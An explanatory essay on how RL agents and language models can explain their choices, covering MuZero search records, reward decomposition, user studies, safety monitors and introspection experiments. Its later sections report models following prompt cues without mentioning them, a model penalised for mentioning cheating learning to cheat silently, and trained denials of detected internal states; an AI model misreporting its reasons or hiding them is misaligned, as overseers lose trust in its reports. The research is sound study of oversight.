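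The imagined positions in a search can also be wrong. For *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues trained MuZero together with a decoder, a network that turns MuZero's internal states back into pictures. They used 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari games. The pictures became less accurate the further MuZero looked ahead, particularly in the Atari games, where balls, ghosts and scores blurred or vanished.

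One of MuZero's search trees in Gomoku contained a stone on an occupied point and a line of play in which White completed five in a row after Black had already won. MuZero's estimate of the outcome still correctly favoured Black. In 500 games, such estimates stayed accurate for about ten imagined moves after the end of the game. The search also averages many estimates, which helps because some err in opposite directions, but running thousands of simulations per move made MuZero play worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman. Still, a search can evidently reach a good decision through positions that could never occur, so an observer shouldn't read each branch as a forecast.

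The record omits actions that the agent never drew. Suppose an engineer asks why the robot didn't stop before the bend. If the actor proposes stopping 5 per cent of the time, three draws will all miss it in 86 per cent of cases, so its absence from the record doesn't mean that the robot evaluated stopping and rejected it. The engineer could use the critic to score stopping afterwards. The score might show whether stopping would have been better, but it can't be part of the reason for the decision, because it didn't exist at the time.

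### Does the choice depend on the record?

Even a complete record explains a decision only if the agent used the recorded values to make it. The agent practically ignored the confidence values from Xie's add-on modules, so a log of them would have looked like an account of its decisions without explaining them.

The simplest check is to edit the record and see whether the action changes. At the bend, the engineer could swap the scores of 6.1 and 5.7. If the robot then enters at 0.9 metres per second, its choice depends on the scores. An agent that always executes its top-scored candidate will always pass this check.

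Other agents don't simply choose the action with the highest score, so the record must include more than scores to explain their choices. MuZero chooses its move according to how many simulations tried each one. If one move averages 0.62 over 12 simulations and another averages 0.60 over 700, MuZero will almost certainly play the second, even though its average is lower. That move may have received so many simulations largely because MuZero's policy favoured it before the search began.

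An agent may also run a search that has little effect on its choice. He et al. cite a study by Hamrick et al. in which, on most tasks, a trained MuZero did about as well with its policy alone as with search. In He et al.'s own three tasks, however, search clearly improved MuZero's results. When the policy alone would have made the same choice, the search record is accurate but not very informative, because the policy already favored that action. An engineer can find the decisions that search changed by recording what the policy would have chosen without it and comparing that with the agent's actual choice.

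### What the points were for

To find out why one action scored higher than another, engineers can split the score by kind of reward. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, describe this method, called reward decomposition. The agent learns a separate action value for each kind of reward c, and the total is their sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summed over all kinds of reward c

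Suppose the delivery robot earns 20 points for a delivery and loses points for time and for damage to the parcel. Its record at the bend might then look like this:

| Speed | Delivery | Time | Damage | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 metres per second | +20.0 | −9.0 | −6.8 | 4.2 |
| 1.2 metres per second | +20.0 | −10.5 | −3.4 | 6.1 |
| 0.9 metres per second | +20.0 | −11.5 | −2.8 | 5.7 |

The reason the robot chose 1.2 metres per second depends on which alternative it is compared with. Compared with 2.0, it gave up 1.5 points of time to avoid 3.4 points of damage. Compared with 0.9, it accepted 0.6 more points of damage to save 1.0 point of time. An explanation of why an agent chose one action rather than another is called contrastive, and a single total isn't enough to give one. The expected payment for delivery is the largest number in every row, but it doesn't help explain the choice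 because it is the same for all three speeds.

The agent chooses by the sum, so the parts contribute to its decision, but they don't explain why the critic expects damage. The parcel might be heavy or the floor wet. Researchers often look for such causes with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the output. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found that the explanations people derive from these maps are often subjective and impossible to falsify. It recommends using the maps to form hypotheses and then testing those separately.

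Anderson and colleagues tested both methods on 124 people with no training in AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it attacked one of four objects each turn. Some saw saliency maps, some saw bars for each kind of expected reward, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's choice, then saw what it did along with any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent worked.

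People who saw both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than the control group. Only eight participants noticed what Anderson and colleagues call paranoia, and all eight had seen the reward bars. The agent expected heavy penalties for hitting its own side, even when it was attacking an enemy. It had learned its values while choosing some actions at random, which occasionally made it attack its allies. The random actions stopped after training, but the values still reflected them. Because the agent played well anyway, nobody would have found this fault by looking only at its moves.

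The explanations did not generally make people better at predicting the agent. When its choice was counterintuitive, every group did worse than random guessing. At three other decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. Some participants tried to use all the information, when a simple rule such as "it attacks the weakest enemy" would have given the right answer. The group with both explanations also ran out of time more often than the other three groups combined.

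A record can contain enough information for a prediction and still be of little use to a person who has eight minutes to study it, so this result is consistent with the large gain that Chung and colleagues found. Their predictor was a neural network trained on up to 50,000 examples, and it received the plan for the moves it had to predict. Anderson's participants saw each explanation only after making their prediction, so they had to generalise from a handful of earlier decisions.

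Reward bars helped more when people were asked about the agent's priorities. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran one study with 127 people and a simulated motorway, and another with 159 people and Ms. Pacman. Participants had to decide, for example, whether an agent gave higher priority to driving fast or to staying in the right-hand lane. In both studies, those who saw reward bars answered more questions correctly than those who saw videos of the agent.

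The bars nearly give the answer away, as Septon and colleagues partly acknowledge when they suggest that the method may have suited the task too well. People did not notice how much the bars had helped. Their accuracy rose but their confidence and satisfaction did not, so asking users whether they find an explanation helpful is a poor way to judge it.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) presents a method that shows people what would have followed from an action the agent didn't take, with or without reward bars. Participants in its study also had to identify the agent's priorities. The other action is easy to try in a simulator, but a robot in a real warehouse would have to predict the outcome with its learned model, which is likely to be least accurate for the actions it rarely takes.

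Predicting an agent's actions is a harder test of understanding, and some studies use it. In *RACCER* (2023), participants studied ten of an agent's decisions with explanations, then predicted its actions in a separate test. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also has people predict an agent's choice, and its baseline explanation gives only the expected reward of two paths.

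### Stopping a bad action in time

A supervisor who wants to prevent harm needs a warning before the agent acts. A plan gives more notice than a score because it may include a disastrous push several moves before the agent makes it. A plan can also include harm that the reward ignores, if the model represents the relevant features, as the modified MuZero's model represented the blue tile. Scores don't reflect such harm, and they tend to be too high for the action the agent is about to take, which is the one the supervisor most needs to judge.

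Rare dangerous actions are hard to predict even with a good plan, because a predictor has few examples to learn from. Agents stepped on the harmless blue tiles often enough to provide those examples. If an agent does something dangerous once in a thousand decisions, a log of 50,000 decisions contains only about 50 cases.

False alarms are another problem, and Chung and colleagues mention them as a risk of their own method. Suppose a monitor catches 90 per cent of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of safe ones. If 100 out of 100,000 actions are dangerous, it will raise 90 justified alarms and 999 false ones. If each alarm shuts the agent down, more than nine out of ten shutdowns will be unnecessary.

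The candidate record allows a milder response. If a monitor rejects 1.2 metres per second at the bend, the robot can fall back on 0.9, which it has already scored at 5.7. The monitor has to check the replacement too, because the critic's second choice may have the same fault as its first.

People can't review every record, so someone has to decide which ones they see. Septon and colleagues used a method called HIGHLIGHTS, which selects situations with large gaps between the agent's scores for different actions. The motorway study used the gap between the best and worst actions, and the Ms. Pacman study used the gap between the best and second best. At the bend, these gaps would be 1.9 and 0.4. The method therefore selects the decisions that matter most according to the agent's own critic. If the critic wrongly gives a dangerous action and a safe one almost the same score, the gap will be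 small and the method will tend to leave that decision out.

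## Whether an agent can say why it chose

Most people who use an agent will never read its candidate record, which contains the numbers it computed while choosing an action. They will ask the agent why it did something, and it will answer in words. That answer is a further output, and the process that produces it may not use those numbers at all.

Engineers might add a language model to the delivery robot so that warehouse staff can ask it questions. The model receives the camera image and the chosen speed, and staff reward it for explanations they find convincing. When someone asks why the robot slowed down at the bend, the model answers that it did so to protect the parcel. This is true, but the model never received the critic's scores and would have given the same answer even if they had been quite different, because it has only learned what sounds like a good reason for slowing down.

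If a separate language model explains the agent's choices, giving it the agent's scores for the candidate actions might not help, because raters would still approve of a plausible guess as much as a true explanation. An agent that is itself a language model uses one network both to choose and to explain, so the system at least contains the information behind the choice. But its explanations are still shaped by ratings from people or programs that can seldom check them against the real cause.

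### How people explain their choices

People can also be wrong about why they chose something. In 1977, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when the experimenters suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour using common beliefs about what causes it, so an outsider with the same beliefs would give much the same explanation.

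Later experiments revealed what psychologists call choice blindness. Participants pointed to the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the photograph of the other one. They usually didn't notice the swap, and they explained a choice they had not made.

People can do better when the question is narrower. Some researchers ask people how much weight they give each feature of an option, such as the price or size of a flat, and compare the answers with the weights that best explain their choices. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the highest correlation found so far is about 0.80, though other studies found people less accurate.

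### Stating the weights behind a choice

Plunkett and colleagues ran a similar test on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They first trained the models to have preferences that nobody could guess, because a model's stated preference for large flats, for example, may only be a guess at what most people like.

They invented 100 decision-makers, each with a different kind of decision. "Macbeth", for example, always chose between flats. The two options differed in five features, each with a random weight w between −100 and +100, and the decision-maker chose the option with the higher score:

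score = Σ wᵢ · xᵢ, summed over the five features

Here x is the amount of a feature on a common scale. For example, suppose there are only two features, and Macbeth's weights are +60 for ceiling height and −20 for floor area. A flat with values of 0.8 and 0.9 scores 48 − 18 = 30, and one with values of 0.5 and 0.1 scores 30 − 2 = 28, so Macbeth chooses the first. The models' training data included 50 choices by each decision-maker but none of the weights.

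Plunkett and colleagues then had the models choose between new options and used these choices to estimate the weights the models were actually using. In separate conversations, where the models couldn't see their choices, the researchers asked them to state the weights.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Intended weights and weights used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights used and weights stated | 0.54 | 0.50 |
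| Weights used and a guess by the original, untrained model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights used and weights stated, after training on correct statements | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The figures are correlations. The models' first statements clearly contained information about their new preferences that common sense could not have supplied, but they accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the weights. For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues trained each model to state the correct weights for half the decision-makers and tested it on the other half.

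This training also made the models better at describing preferences they already had. For GPT-4o the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71, and for GPT-4o-mini from 0.40 to 0.70. That is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because such preferences tend to follow common sense and another model might have guessed them. The training may also have improved how the models expressed their preferences in numbers rather than how well they knew them.

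Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Training on Macbeth's choices might have separately taught a model to choose like Macbeth and to describe Macbeth's preferences correctly. The description would then be accurate without drawing on the process that makes the choice.

### Noticing a concept placed in the activations

One way to test whether a model's report depends on its internal state is to change that state and see if the report changes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models. To get a pattern for a concept such as bread, Lindsey asked a model to talk about the word, recorded its activations and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its network, added the pattern to its activations and asked whether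 it noticed anything.

The model succeeded if it reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 did this in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the models in public use reported one. Injecting a concept also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result.

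Most trials failed, some of them oddly. For example, after an injection of "ocean", the model's answer was that it noticed nothing and that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the concept.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's response where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 called it an accident. But when Lindsey also added the activation pattern for "bread" to the activations from before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intended. The text was the same in both cases, so the model's answer must have depended on its earlier activations. Still, it might not have been checking its intentions, because the added pattern may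 have worked like an earlier mention of bread in the conversation and made the word less surprising.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts and two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection when there was none. When there was one, Qwen reported it in 4 to 54 per cent of its coherent answers, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14 per cent. Three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple".

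If Qwen had partly recognised the concept, its wrong guesses should have resembled that concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual and then guess what it is, much as Nisbett and Wilson's account would suggest people do. Even detection needs careful controls, because with one of the settings that worked well for injected thoughts, Qwen also claimed in 29 per cent of trials to feel as though it had hands.

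*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) finds that in a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, detecting an injected pattern and naming it rely on largely different parts of the network. By default, certain features make the model answer "no" when asked whether a pattern has been injected. An injected pattern activates other features that suppress the first set, which allows the model to answer "yes". The base version of Gemma, without the training that turns a model into an assistant, answered "yes" about 40 per cent of the time whether or not there was an injection.

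This later training makes the reports more accurate, but it also seems to teach models to deny having inner states. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests, the model's detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose only from 0 to 7.3 per cent. A model that answers "no" may therefore have detected the injection but learned not to say so. The wording of the prompt can also have a large effect. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a document about introspection lowered a Llama model's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, although it helped a Qwen model.

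Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether the models detect injections or only that something is odd. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but did not alter its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had passed a version of Lindsey's test, often reported these trials as injections too. Even when "manipulated prompt" was one of the possible answers, the models could not reliably tell prompt manipulations from injections.

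Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a system might monitor its own state well without knowing what had disturbed it, so their result doesn't rule out introspection. But it makes the reports much less informative for an observer, who would want to know whether a strange decision came from the instructions or from a fault in the network.

### Stating how sure it is

Confidence is the self-report that users ask for most. A model can act on its uncertainty without describing it, as Kumaran and colleagues' models did when they declined questions. When a model does describe its uncertainty, different ways of asking may produce contradictory answers.

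Cacioli (2026), in *Before You Interpret the Profile*, gave 20 language models 524 test items. After answering each item, a model had to keep or withdraw its answer and decide whether to bet that it was correct. DeepSeek-R1, trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, both withdrew its answer and bet that it was correct on 32.6 per cent of the items. No other model did so on more than 0.6 per cent.

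R1's bets were almost useless as a guide to whether its answers were right, because it bet on almost everything, including 98.7 per cent of its wrong answers. It withdrew 94.6 per cent of its correct answers but, as the paper's figures imply, only about 8 per cent of its wrong ones. An observer could therefore have detected its errors very well by treating every withdrawal as a sign of a correct answer. Perhaps the model misunderstood the instruction, or the scoring program misread its replies. The exact figures are doubtful, because the paper is a single-author preprint and its breakdown of R1's decisions covers only 248 of the 524 items.

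Language models often can't separate their right answers from their wrong ones well enough for their stated confidence to agree with the truth, which is the obvious standard for it. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a model that was wrong 25 per cent of the time and whose confidence had a type 2 area of 0.71, which is within the usual range. The model had to give up 52 per cent of its correct answers to bring its errors down to 5 per cent by declining doubtful questions.

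Yona and colleagues propose that a model's words should match its uncertainty. "I am sure" would mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am not sure" that it might give a different one. They call this faithful uncertainty. It doesn't protect against consistent mistakes, because a model that gives the same wrong date every time would be faithful in saying it was sure.

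Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, train models to do this. The model writes several answers to a question and attaches a confidence to each sentence. The training software estimates its real uncertainty from how far these same answers agree with one another. Let F be the share of sentences for which the stated and measured confidence are close. The model also has to predict this share, and the quality of its prediction is

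Z = 1 − (F_predicted − F)²

Suppose an answer has four sentences and the confidence is about right for three of them, so F is 0.75. If the model predicts 0.25, Z is 0.75. A perfect prediction would make Z equal to 1.

Ordinary reinforcement learning of this kind strengthens an answer according to its advantage, here its reward minus the average reward of all the answers to the same question. Liu and colleagues separate out the part of the advantage that comes from faithful confidence and, if it is positive, multiply it by 1 + Z. An advantage of +0.20 becomes +0.35 with the poor prediction and +0.40 with the perfect one. The model gets the most credit when its confidence is faithful and it correctly predicts this. Other rewards, for correct answers and for confidence that matches accuracy, keep the model from getting worse at either as it becomes more faithful.

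Liu and colleagues tested several models on ten tasks and report gains of up to 63 per cent over standard reinforcement learning. The reward depends only on whether the stated confidence agrees with the sampled answers, not on how the model arrives at it. A model could learn that it tends to give inconsistent answers about obscure people and lower its confidence whenever it sees an unfamiliar name. This rule would help a reader, but an outsider could also learn it by seeing enough of the model's answers. In the last step, another language model, which has no access to the first model's uncertainty, turns the numbers into the phrases the user reads, such as "probably".

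### Written reasoning as evidence

Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning often write out their reasoning before they act. They may list several options, find a fault in one and settle on another, producing what looks like a plain-language record of the candidates. The advantage of this text over an explanation given afterwards is that it can help cause the decision, because the model uses it as it continues. This is most likely when a problem takes more steps than the network can complete without writing anything down.

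The reward usually depends on the outcome, so it favours reasoning that leads to good actions, whether or not that reasoning mentions what determined the choice. In Schmied and colleagues' bandit experiments, models even worked out the recommended choice correctly and then made a different one.

Researchers commonly test whether written reasoning is faithful by planting a cue in the prompt, such as a hint at the answer. Models often follow the cue without mentioning it in their reasoning. Plunkett and colleagues point out that these studies show what a model mentions without being asked, not what it could report if asked. They add that even accurate reasoning may come from common sense about the problem rather than knowledge of the model's own workings.

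Training a model's written reasoning directly is risky, because a model penalised for mentioning cheating may learn to cheat without mentioning it. Plunkett and colleagues suggest instead training models to describe their own processes accurately, which they hope would also make the written reasoning more faithful. This works for weights that engineers can check against the model's choices. Nobody knows whether the accuracy would carry over to motives that engineers can't check, which are the ones an overseer would most want to know about.

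### Tests for a self-report

A self-report should predict behaviour, preferably where a merely plausible explanation would predict something else. If the delivery robot slowed down to protect the parcel, it should take the same bend faster when it is empty, whereas if it slowed down because the bend was sharp, the parcel should make no difference. Plunkett and colleagues' models passed a test of this kind, since random weights provide almost no basis for a plausible guess.

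The agent's report should also be more accurate than a prediction by an outside observer with the same data. In 2024, Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own answers and found that each did so better than a different model trained on the same answers. As Plunkett and colleagues explain, a model could do this by silently working out its answer and then describing it. Predicting an answer this way doesn't necessarily mean the model can explain why it chose that answer. Song and colleagues set a stricter standard in 2025, requiring a self-report to be more reliable than anything an outsider could achieve with the same or less computing.

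Some apparent self-knowledge is no more accurate than an outsider's prediction. In one experiment that Singh and colleagues re-examined, a language model had learned that the capital of France was Paris but was given a text claiming it was Rome. From 30 examples, it had to learn to predict how strongly its own activations favoured each answer. Two models classified between 42 and 54 per cent of cases correctly. A simple classifier that received only the words "France" and "Rome" got between 50 and 57 per cent right. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the classifier could learn from more examples than the models. Still, the models' scores are no evidence of self-knowledge if a classifier can match them without access to the activations.

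Finally, an agent's report of its reasons should change when the internal cause of that report changes. Lindsey's injections test this directly for reports that a concept is present, but not for reports of why a choice was made. For Macbeth's flats, researchers could change the model's activations to shift the weight it gives ceiling height, then check whether its choices and the weight it states shift together. Shifting the weight through further training would be less convincing, because training might change the choices and the stated weight separately.

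A system can pass even this test with a simple rule. Singh and colleagues imagine one that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations become unusually large. Its reports would be accurate and would depend on the right cause, yet few people would call the rule introspective. The difference between such a rule and introspection matters to a philosopher who wants to know whether the system represents its own states, though an engineer who needs a reliable alarm can ignore it.

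For an agent with a separate critic, the test is easier to run because engineers can edit the scores. At the bend, 1.2 metres per second scored 6.1 and 0.9 scored 5.7. If the engineers raise the critic's predicted damage at 1.2 from 3.4 points to 4.4, its score drops to 5.1 and the robot slows to 0.9 to protect the parcel. If they instead raise the time penalty at 1.2 from 10.5 points to 14.5, as if the critic had predicted a queue, the score drops to 2.1 and the robot again slows to 0.9, but mainly to save time. The camera image and the chosen speed are the same in both cases, so a language model given only these will produce the same explanation twice, and at least one of its answers will miss the main reason.
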